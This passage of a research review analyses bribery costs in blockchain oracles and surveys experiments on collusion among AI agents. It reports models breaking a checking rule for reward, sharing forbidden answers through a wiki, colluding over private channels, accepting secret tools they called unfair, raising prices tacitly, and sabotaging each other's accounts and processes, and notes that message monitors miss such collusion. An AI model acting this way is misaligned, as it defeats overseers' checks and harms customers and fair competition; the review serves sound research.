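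The P + epsilon trick fails here because it relies on voters being paid for matching the majority, whereas the second tier pays them for being right. A node that could win $4,000 by raising an alert will stay silent only if it receives more than that when the attack succeeds, so the attacker has to pay the bribe.

The result depends on the nodes having separate owners. If one firm runs three of the seven nodes, it can collect the reward only once, so a single bribe is enough to silence all three and the total falls to about $20,000. The result also depends on the second tier always giving the correct answer, which Breidenbach and colleagues assume. They suggest building it from nodes with a strong record or from many more nodes than the first tier has. If an attacker could corrupt the second tier for $10,000, corrupting the oracle would cost only that much, however many nodes the first tier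 had.

Diversity is particularly valuable in this design because one node that notices a mistake can correct it. Suppose each of seven nodes is wrong on one question in ten. If their errors are independent, all seven will be wrong together about once in ten million questions. If they run on the same model and always err together, all seven will be wrong on one question in ten, and none will raise an alert, however large the reward.

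According to Chainlink, its first staking release protected only one price feed, for ether in dollars, with a pool of 25 million of its LINK tokens and a system for raising alerts.

### Juries that grow with each appeal: Kleros

*Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes Kleros as a protocol that uses crowdsourced jurors to apply a set of rules to a dispute. It reduces the cost of each decision by asking only a few jurors at first. To be eligible, people stake the protocol's token, PNK, and the protocol draws jurors at random, with a higher chance for those who stake more. Jurors who vote for the final ruling share the fees, along with the stakes that the other jurors lose. Anyone who disagrees with a ruling can pay for an appeal to a new jury of twice the size plus one.

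Schuh (2026) calculated what bribery would cost under this rule in *Accord*, a similar court for the Solana blockchain. Juries of 3, 7, 15 and 31 have majorities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so an attacker whose opponent appeals every time must buy 30 votes in total. The attacker must also compensate each bribed juror for the lost fee and stake.

Schuh's example is a freelance contract worth $2,000. Each juror earns a fee of $5 and loses 200 units of stake for voting against the final ruling. If a unit is worth a dollar, buying 30 votes costs at least $6,150, about three times what the attacker could steal. But that penalty is 40 times the fee, and Schuh gives the common range as 2 to 10 times. At 10 times the fee, the total falls to $1,650 and the attack becomes profitable.

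The cost of the attack also depends on whether the victim appeals. If the victim doesn't, the attacker only has to buy the first jury, which costs $410 even with the harsh penalty. Taking the case through all three appeals would cost the victim $545 up front, of which $265 comes back at the end. That is worthwhile for a $2,000 claim but not for a $50 one. The attacker can also pay the victim to let the appeal deadline pass.

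An attacker with a large stake may not need bribes, because some of its own accounts will be among the jurors. Schuh's formula gives these chances of holding a majority:

| Attacker's share of the stake | Jury of 3 | Jury of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 1% |
| 60% | 65% | 87% |

Appeals protect against an attacker who controls a large minority, but they help one who already has a majority. Kleros's last resort against a majority attacker is a fork, in which users split off a new version of the token. Larger juries are more accurate only if their members are right more often than not and err independently, so thirty-one jurors that run on the same model may be little more accurate than one.

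Random selection prevents an attacker from approaching jurors in advance, but a P + epsilon contract can offer a bribe to whoever is drawn. Kleros makes such bribes expensive by rewarding a lone honest juror. If all the other jurors in a round vote falsely and an appeal corrects the verdict, the honest juror collects all the stakes they lose. Nethermind calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect. In a jury of 31 with penalties of $200, the lone honest juror would receive $6,000. To offer every juror more than that, an attacker would have to lock up about $186,000. As with Chainlink's watchdogs, this sum grows with the square of the number of participants.

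One attacker in the Doges pilot avoided this by offering the bribe only to jurors in whichever round turned out to be the last, so that no later jury could vindicate a dissenter. But jurors who expected an appeal had little reason to accept, and the case went through five appeals before reaching a round that everyone knew was final. The bribe lost that round by 98 votes to 24.

### A fixed AI answer and a supermajority: Gensyn

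Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* (2026) proposes having an AI model give the first answer and letting token holders overturn it only with a supermajority. Gensyn says it is developing an oracle on these principles.

The first answer must be what Gensyn calls credibly neutral, meaning it depends on the facts and not on who has bet on what. The operator approximates this by fixing the model and its prompt before the market opens, whereas a human proposer can see the bets and may have a bet of their own.

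Let e be the AI's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. Gensyn assumes that one attacker controls some of the votes and that everyone else votes honestly for the right answer. There are two cases:

- The AI is right, with probability 1 − e. The attacker must overturn a correct answer and needs a share of α.
- The AI is wrong, with probability e. The attacker only has to stop the honest voters from reaching α, for which a share of just over 1 − α is enough.

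A higher threshold makes the first attack harder and the second easier. Gensyn measures the ease of each by the share of votes that the attacker does not need, multiplies it by the probability of that case, and defines vulnerability as the larger of the two products:

vulnerability = max{(1 − e)(1 − α), eα}.

As α rises, (1 − e)(1 − α) falls and eα grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This happens at α = 1 − e, where the vulnerability is e(1 − e).

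| AI's error rate | Best threshold | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.048 |
| 17% | 83% | 0.141 |

If the attacker can influence the first answer, it can choose whichever case is easier. The vulnerability is then the larger of α and 1 − α, which is never below 0.5 and equals 0.5 only with a simple majority. UMA requires 65% of staked tokens, but Gensyn analyses a simplified version of its vote with a 50% threshold. Gensyn concludes that this threshold is the best available to an oracle without a neutral first answer.

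Gensyn's vulnerability is not the probability of a successful attack. Under the same assumptions, that probability depends on how many votes the attacker has:

| Attacker's share of votes | Simple majority | 95% threshold, AI wrong on 5% | 83% threshold, AI wrong on 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 5% | 17% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The supermajority greatly limits an attacker with 60% of the votes. But it is worse than a simple majority against one with 25%, roughly the share that Schuh attributes to a single actor in a disputed UMA vote in March 2025. That attacker could do nothing under a simple majority if everyone else voted honestly, but under the supermajority it could preserve any AI error that suited it. Which rule is safer depends on how concentrated the votes are, and UMA's are highly concentrated.

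A higher threshold also makes the assumption about the other voters more important. At 95%, a wrong answer stands if just 6% of voters misread the question, even with no attacker. If several large holders collude, their combined votes count as the attacker's share.

An average error rate can mislead too. Gensyn acknowledges that language models tend to make predictable errors, such as siding with whichever account sounds more confident. If attackers can run the fixed model themselves, they can search for questions it gets wrong and bet on those, where the relevant error rate is close to 100%. Gensyn suggests testing the model on past questions and adjusting the threshold to its confidence in each answer, which works only if that confidence matches how often the model is right.

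### Limits of slashing

A program can slash a stake automatically only when it can prove a fault. If a node signs two conflicting versions of a ledger, the signatures are the proof. A false report about the outside world provides no such proof, because the program can only compare it with other reports. *ECO/CPO-DAG* looks for contradictions between the signed claims of different parties and needs just one honest observer to expose a lie, but it cannot catch parties who coordinate their claims so that no two can be checked against each other.

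When an oracle has no proof of who was wrong, it must let a vote or a higher panel decide, and an honest dissenter may then pay the penalty. Leaving aside any share of other jurors' lost stakes, a juror in Schuh's court who earns $5 for agreeing with the final ruling and loses $50 otherwise must be 91% sure of matching that ruling to break even. With a penalty of $200, it must be 98% sure. A larger stake deters bribery, but it also gives an honest juror with doubts a reason to vote as it expects the others to, or to stay away. AI jurors that run on the same model as the majority would find it easiest to predict the majority's vote.

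Fear of betrayal may weaken a cartel of voters. When the winners share a fixed reward, each earns the most if the majority is narrow. A voter therefore gains by promising to join an attack and then voting honestly. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* calls this the double-agent incentive. However, voters in a commit-and-reveal ballot can prove their votes to one another ahead of time, which would expose most double agents.

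UMA's rules, for example, don't penalise a coalition that wins the vote. Buterin (2015) wrote in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that, for blockchains in general, an attack costs nothing if the attacker is big enough to succeed.

Like UMA, Schuh therefore relies on a collapse in the staked token's price to punish a corrupt majority. This threat works best against an attacker who owns a large share of the tokens, and even that attacker could offset the loss by betting against the token.

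The threat of a fall in the token's price is a much weaker defence against bribery. A small voter whose vote will not change the outcome suffers the same fall whether or not it takes the bribe, so the fall gives it no reason to refuse. The token can also lose value for unrelated reasons. If its price halves, the dollar value of every stake halves too, while the bets that depend on the oracle are worth as much as before.

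## Experiments on how collusion starts among AI agents

In several experiments, language models have colluded without being told to, sometimes without discussing it. The stake formulas, however, assume that somebody decides to cheat.

### Rewards that favour breaking a rule

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game in which two agents check each other's work, but the reward pulls against the rule for checking it. Two later papers reuse the game and describe it in detail: Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) and *PROVE*, by Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026). It lasts ten episodes, and each one runs as follows:

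1. Each agent does a task of its own, such as deciding whether a short program contains a bug. The software logs every step.
2. The agents exchange messages of up to 200 characters over five rounds.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth, and a review tells them which verdicts were wrong.
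5. Each agent writes a private note about the episode, which it can read in later ones.

The logs are thousands of characters long and five messages can carry at most 1,000, so an agent can only follow the rule by rejecting. But the other agent's work is usually correct. Agents solved about 87% of their tasks in the runs of Luo and colleagues, so rejecting earns 1.3 points on average and accepting earns 8.7. The agents are instructed to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so an agent that accepts disobeys its instructions.

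Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the logs in 94% of runs. That figure counts a run even if it happened only once. Luo and colleagues also counted episodes, using ten of the original runs for each model:

| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted | Runs in which this happened at all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% |
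| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was also the best of the ten models at the tasks themselves. Skill doesn't protect against this kind of collusion, because blind acceptance earns more when agents are right more often.

Most pairs began colluding without an agreement. An agent that followed the rule kept reading that its verdict was wrong. It then wrote itself a note that relaxed the rule, accepted in the next episode, and read that it was right. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote such a note before they first accepted. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting 64% of the time after such a note and 11% of the time after any other note.

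Other pairs agreed openly. One Gemini agent proposed in the chat, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". When Cahyono repeated the game with three models and kept 15 colluding pairs from each, five Gemini pairs, four DeepSeek pairs and no GPT-6-Luna pairs had started with an explicit agreement. In the other 36 pairs, one agent had relaxed the rule privately.

A control group links this behaviour to the reward. Cahyono ran another 15 pairs of each model for ten episodes without any reward, and no pair ever accepted each other's work.

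It is less clear whether all of this counts as coordination. An agent in this game earns a higher reward by accepting whatever its partner does, so unlike a member of a price cartel, it has nothing to gain by betraying its partner. Two agents can therefore each learn to accept independently. Cahyono's finding that agents went on accepting beside a new partner that refused to supports this explanation. The check fails whether or not the agents are coordinating. In the runs of Luo and colleagues, about one verdict in ten approved faulty work.

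An oracle would create the same pressure if it required evidence reporters could not get and then paid them for matching the final answer.

### Reactions to a rival's price

The older evidence comes from pricing. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps an estimate of how much each price will earn, given the prices in the last round. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After long training, two such programs charged more than the competitive price. They also responded to a price cut with several rounds of low prices before gradually returning to the high ones, much as the theory of price wars suggests.

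High prices alone don't prove that programs have learned to coordinate. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that seemingly collusive results can come from poor exploration. A program that stops experimenting too early may keep its price high because it never learned that undercutting its rival is profitable. Researchers can distinguish this mistake from collusion by forcing one program to cut its price. If the rival retaliates and makes the cut unprofitable, the threat of retaliation is keeping prices high, but if it does nothing, the first program has been missing a chance to profit from a lower price. Calvano and colleagues' programs did retaliate, but the objection still applies to any study that reports only prices.

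Another objection was that few firms seemed likely to use Q-learning programs in practice, because they need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them easily. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents without these drawbacks. Two language models set prices in a repeated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each received all past prices and its own sales but not the formula for demand, and they could not exchange messages. The instruction to each was to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of retaliation, price wars or the fact that the rival was a computer.

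Prices rose quickly above the competitive level. They rose further when the prompt repeated that long-run profit was what mattered, and the two sellers together then earned almost as much as a monopolist would. A prompt that mentioned selling more by charging less led to lower prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. A firm could therefore raise its prices towards the monopoly level with an instruction that would not look suspicious to a regulator. The results held in a later check with GPT-5.2 and when the two sellers used different pricing agents.

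Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause. They restarted a market from an earlier round, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run that warned against price wars, and let the agent continue. It set substantially higher prices than it had without the passage. So concern about price wars raises prices, at least when it appears in an agent's written reasoning.

Retaliation may not fully explain the high prices, since prices in Lee's markets stayed high even when agents failed to retaliate. Cahyono tried a version of the same market with GPT-6-Luna but abandoned it because new agents showed no competitive behaviour to return to. Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model may favour high prices from the start.

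Sellers can also collude by dividing up the market. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), language models decided how much of each of several goods to produce. The models came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate this experiment.

An operator might unknowingly train its agents to collude. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had one language model repeatedly rewrite the strategic advice that two pricing agents shared. The agents settled into stable collusion. Many developers already use software to improve their prompts, and a program that selects the most profitable wording may select advice that keeps prices high.

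Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with larger groups, in which three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

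The second result is weaker evidence of collusion than the first, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed hard. Prices far above cost would suggest collusion, but Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost these prices were.

The same report describes a separate experiment in which agents sabotaged one another because their goals were incompatible, which is close to the opposite of collusion. Three copies of one model were each told to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing one another's processes. This suggests a risk in giving agents different goals as a defence against collusion, since agents that won't cooperate in cheating may not cooperate in anything else. The outcome varied greatly by model. With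 Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all.

### Answers that stand out to similar models

Agents can also coordinate on a focal point before seeing anything the others do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this in people and 16 language models, using open questions such as "name a city". Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and others earned one for differing from their partner.

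| Goal | Two people gave the same answer | Two copies of one model gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Copies of the same model agreed more often than people did even when agreement was neither rewarded nor penalised, so part of their success comes from default behaviour. The rest is strategic, because they agreed more when matching was rewarded and less when it was penalised. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference.

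Pairs of different models agreed less often under all three sets of instructions. They were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

Language models have difficulty giving different answers from each other and randomise poorly, which weakens DanielVarga's idea that identical agents could exploit a P + epsilon bribe by randomising their votes. In the same study, however, models differed more often when they first listed many answers and then picked one at random.

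Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found more limits. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored each group by the chance that two randomly chosen members give the same answer. For example, if six of ten agents choose A, three choose B and one chooses C, that chance is 40%.

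When the task was to match, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Prompting the models to pick the most culturally relevant option largely closed the gap. Models from the same family matched considerably more often than a mixed group. More reasoning didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse. One model wrote longer and longer justifications, then often chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

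Similarity doesn't always favour collusion. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents all betrayed one another at the same time, and all did worse as a result.

In these games, agents try to match one another, which is harmless in itself. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a model would use their ability to match to break a rule. They modelled their game on an incident in which AI agents made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki and used it to pass one another information that helped with their tasks.

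In the game, between 2 and 128 copies take a four-question quiz with invented answers. Each copy's notes contain two of the answers. All the copies can write on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's, and doesn't reveal that the other participants are copies.

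The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that a copy gets right after reading them on a page that another copy wrote. It averaged 17% with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, it ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, mainly because copies of some models posted their answers more often. Larger or more capable models didn't collude more.

Much of the growth follows from simple probability. Suppose a copy looks under one title, and each copy that knows the answer has a 10% chance of having posted it there. With *h* such copies, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.9^*h*, which is 10% for one copy, 57% for eight and 99.9% for 64. The measured rates rise more slowly because some copies look under titles that nobody uses. Tan and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the collusion rate of groups of up to 16 copies from the behaviour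 of pairs, usually to within about two percentage points.

The largest groups mostly colluded more than predicted, because copies also reacted to what they read. Gemma copies posted an answer 38% of the time after seeing a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time after seeing one with 32 to 63.

Forbidding collusion reduced it in eight of the 14 models tested. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55% of cases without the rule, when sharing answers was arguably just teamwork, but never colluded under the rule. Gemma 3 27B still colluded in 73% of cases when the rule was in place.

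Tan and colleagues also tested different models together. Two Gemma copies chose the same title 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy did so only 5% of the time. As a result, copies mostly colluded with other copies of the same model. In a group of four Qwen and four Gemma copies, the Qwen copies colluded in 40% of cases, close to the 37% in a group of four Qwen copies alone. On this evidence, replacing half the copies with a different model protects against collusion about as well as removing them.

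The wiki also shows how agents can use a focal point to start communicating without arranging it first. The copies only had to guess where to leave their answers, because they could then read one another's answers there. A reporter in an oracle network who wanted accomplices would also have to guess where to find them, and reporters that run on the same model would more easily guess the same place.

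### Private channels inside a team

Collusion can also occur among agents that are supposed to work toward the same goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for teams of agents that schedule meetings, assign software jobs or transfer hospital patients. In each task, the team's score is the sum of its members' scores. Because every choice has a known value, the tests can detect collusion in what agents do as well as in what they write.

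The main tool is regret, the difference between what happened and what could have happened. Suppose agents A and B form a coalition in a team of four, with these made-up scores:

| Agent | Score | Best score available by changing only its own choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The team scored 29. If the best possible total was 38 and the worst was 8, the team's regret is 9 out of a possible 30, or 0.3. The average regret is 0.5 inside the coalition and 3.5 outside it. The coalition advantage is the difference, 3.0. A positive number means the coalition chose better than the others.

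This measure can miss some collusion. If A and B take the best jobs and leave nothing good for C and D, the outsiders score badly but have no better choice, so their regret is zero.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a team a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and compared the results with a team that had only a public channel. Another language model rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The researchers repeated the test with a prompt that told the pair to maximise their own joint score.

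| Change after adding a private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The rating of the messages rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

*COLOSSEUM* presents the first column as evidence that most models tend to collude when they get the chance. The count alone is weak evidence for that. If the channel had no effect and the changes were random, at least 11 of 19 models would show an increase about one time in three, and at least 15 of 19 would about 1% of the time. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, which could help them without any bad intent. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from collusion. In their example of an uninstructed exchange, one agent claims a task and suggests, "Let's avoid duplicates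 and cover more ground!"

Some pairs used their messages to plan collusion but then chose actions that gave them no advantage, which *COLOSSEUM* calls collusion on paper. Others gained an advantage although their messages looked innocent. Across the 19 models, the rating of a pair's messages had a weak negative correlation with the pair's advantage, −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. An overseer who reads only the messages would therefore raise false alarms about some pairs and miss others.

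A coalition's success also depended on its members' jobs. In the hospital task, coalitions ordered to collude succeeded more reliably if they included the agent that hands out shared resources.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two competitive games a secret channel or secret strategic hints, and described these tools as unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, and many wrote in their explanations that the tool was unfair.

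Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every such offer. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. Their refusals seem to have depended more on the mention of unfairness than on what the tool could do. But the offer came from the game, and some agents may have assumed that whoever ran the game approved of it.

### What laboratory designs can and cannot establish

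Experiments can establish causes, which records from real markets rarely do. A researcher can return an agent to an earlier moment, change one sentence and run it again, but nobody can do this with a human cartel. This is why the unrewarded pairs in the joint-task game and the transplanted reasoning in the pricing game are strong evidence.

The rates are much less transferable, and neither 94% nor 56% predicts how often agents will collude elsewhere. Shi and colleagues' game makes honest approval impossible, and Cahyono calls it reasonable for an agent to adapt to a rule nobody can follow. A checker that could obtain the full log might behave better. Tan and colleagues made collusion harder than it was in the real incident, where the wiki had a directory.

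In the wiki game, the share of games with at least one case of collusion reaches 99% with 16 copies because a larger group has more chances to collude, so Tan and colleagues reported the rate of collusion per chance instead.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic but didn't measure whether the models noticed. A model might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or cheat more freely because it thinks it is playing a game.

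Most of these experiments also lack the defences that oracles rely on. The agents earned points or simulated profits and had no deposit to lose. They rarely had to report a fact that anyone could check. No outsider could earn a reward by exposing them, whereas a disputer on UMA can.

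## Experiments on whether mixing models reduces collusion

Different models rarely guessed the same page title in the wiki game, but pricing agents have less to guess because they can usually see their rivals' prices. Keppo and colleagues and Lee both tested whether mixing such agents reduces collusion. Their results agree fairly well where the experiments overlap, but the two studies mixed different things, so their overall findings seem to conflict.

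### Mixing goals, data and algorithms

Keppo and colleagues gave most of their sellers the same model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights that reasons in writing before it answers. In each round, an agent received its cost, its discount factor, the plan it had last written for itself, and a record of up to 100 past rounds. The record normally showed the agent's own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. The agent never received the demand formula. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and myopic agents had one of 0, so only the current round counted for them. Each market ran ten times. A run stopped once prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

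With two sellers, the competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Collusion index | Rounds until the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 | 195 |
| Patient, with 32 and 14 billion weights | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 | 458 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 | 141 |
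| One sees both sellers' prices, one only its own | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 | 151 |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | – | Never settled |
| Language model and a frozen Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | – | Never settled |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 0 | 159 |

The collusion index is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture. The values here are calculated from the study's demand formula, assuming both sellers charge the average price. A price rise of 22% gave the two patient agents about 91% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have earned. For the Q-learning runs, the study reports only the lower of the two prices in the last round, so the figures of 2% and 8% probably understate what customers paid.

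When one seller is completely myopic, the theory of patience predicts that both will charge 1.47. In the run the study describes in detail, the patient seller instead settled at about 1.65 and the myopic seller at about 1.60. The patient seller wrote that it was avoiding a price war, and the myopic seller planned to stay slightly below its rival. Under the demand formula, the best price for a single round against a rival at 1.65 is about 1.55. A patient seller can therefore raise a myopic rival's price by keeping its own price high, without threatening to punish anyone.

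Unequal data also worked somewhat differently from the theory, in which a seller cheats because its rival can't detect the cheating. In the detailed run, the two sellers never reached a high price from which one of them could defect. The seller without price data chose 1.60 at the start and stayed there, writing that it was being cautious because it didn't know what its rival charged. The informed seller tried 1.65 and then 1.55, and kept 1.55 after its rival reacted to neither price.

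The Q-learning program first trained against another Q-learning program until its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. It then competed against a language model. In one run, the language model held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation. The program kept jumping between prices according to its table of past results, so the language model eventually cut its price to 1.51. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to incompatible signals, because a program that has only learned which price to charge after each pair of prices can't recognise a steady high price as an offer to cooperate. When the program kept learning, it changed its price even more often. Some of those extra changes may have come from the program trying prices at random, which it would do less over a longer run.

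The pair with different numbers of weights took more than twice as long to reach stable prices as two equal models, but ended at almost the same price. The larger model changed its price less often, and the smaller one gradually moved towards the larger one's price. Once the smaller model had settled into a narrow range of prices, the larger one undercut it, charging 1.75 against 1.80. At those prices the larger model earns about 15% more than the smaller one.

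### More sellers running the same model

The same study also increased the number of patient sellers. It reports prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But it measures all of these against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Solving the study's demand formula for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

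| Patient sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise over 1.47, as reported | Rise over the right competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

With three sellers, prices reached the full monopoly level. That level is exactly 2.00, a round number that agents might pick anyway, so the result may be partly luck. With four sellers, prices took an average of 542 rounds to settle. With five, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and the agents wrote more about being undercut. Even so, the lowest price among the five sellers in the last round was about 15% above the competitive price. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion in these experiments, but less than the published percentages suggest.

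### The check with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each.

| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 57% | 0.14 |
| One sees both sellers' prices, one only its own | 2.09 | 42% | 0.83 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 36% | 0.96 |
| Both myopic | 1.05 | −29% | Below 0 |

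The study treats this as confirmation, since differences between the agents lowered the price again. But in this check, diversity helped the sellers as well as their customers. The two patient agents had priced so far above the monopoly level of 1.92 that many customers stopped buying, and each agent earned little more than it would have under competition. The mixed pairs charged less and came much closer to the monopoly profit. Prices stayed at least 36% above the competitive level.

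### Mixing providers

Lee kept the goal and the data the same for every seller and changed only the model. The four models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its provider's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the lowest level. Each agent saw all four sellers' prices for the last 20 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. Four markets used one model for all the sellers, six used two models for two sellers each, and one used all four models. Lee ran each of the 11 markets 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and took the results from the last 50 rounds.

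The table gives the average collusion index for each combination. Bold figures are for markets in which all four sellers ran the same model.

| | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | **0.79** | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **Gemini** | 0.92 | **0.72** | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 0.73 | **0.24** | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | −0.04 | 0.35 | −0.11 | **−0.15** |

The market with one seller on each model scored 0.02.

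On average, Claude sellers captured 79% of the possible gain from monopoly, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. Results varied widely between runs. For example, half of the DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price of 1.33, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

GPT's average price of 2.62 was well above the monopoly price of 2.05, even though its result looks like competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. At 3.00, so few customers buy that each seller earns 0.03 a round, less than half of the 0.08 it would earn at the competitive price. In two other runs, prices fell below cost. The GPT agents' plans contained no calculation of profit, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so all the sellers followed whichever one had last changed its price. Customers were slightly worse off than under a monopoly.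 Four of the 20 Gemini markets similarly got stuck at 3.00, every Gemini agent's starting price.

### Which mixtures raised or lowered collusion

The index averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the uniform ones. The results varied so much that a gap this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

Individual mixtures differed much more. Gemini with Claude scored 0.92, higher than either model alone, and Gemini raised DeepSeek's index from 0.24 to 0.73. Claude with DeepSeek scored 0.33, below the 0.52 average of their two uniform markets, and Claude with GPT also scored below the average of their uniform markets.

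Lee attributes these differences to each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices fell for about 30 rounds. After that, Gemini changed its price in only 8% of rounds and Claude in 3%, so the market stayed near the level it had reached. Markets with two Gemini sellers started higher and tended to settle higher. Claude started lower, and DeepSeek pulled Claude's price down further in the opening rounds by cutting its own price after 63% of new undercuts. This explanation fits the price records, but Lee didn't test it directly, for example by making Gemini open at 2.50.

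The evidence for any particular pair is also weak. Lee tested seven mixtures, which makes it more likely that at least one would show an effect by chance. After a standard correction for this, none of the effects is significant on the main test. The effect for the market with all four models is significant on a second test. That market had an average price of 1.41 and ended near the competitive level in half of its runs. Lee attributes this to the market having only one Gemini seller, and says the three other sellers pulled down that seller's opening price.

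That market is the study's best evidence that variety itself might help, but it also contained a GPT seller. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Mixtures of the other three models settled about as often as uniform markets did. Lee didn't run a market with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek but no GPT, which would have shown whether three providers are better than two.

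### Who earned the gain

Gemini tended to raise the price, but other sellers profited more from the increase than Gemini did. In markets with both models, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By charging six cents less, the DeepSeek sellers reached an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. A DeepSeek seller was much better off facing Gemini than facing three other copies of DeepSeek.

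Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with all four models, Claude came first, with 0.16, and DeepSeek second, with 0.12, although Lee says the order was the same as in the pairings. GPT did badly even when its average price was close to its partner's, because it tended to charge more than its partner just after the partner cut its price and less just after the partner raised it.

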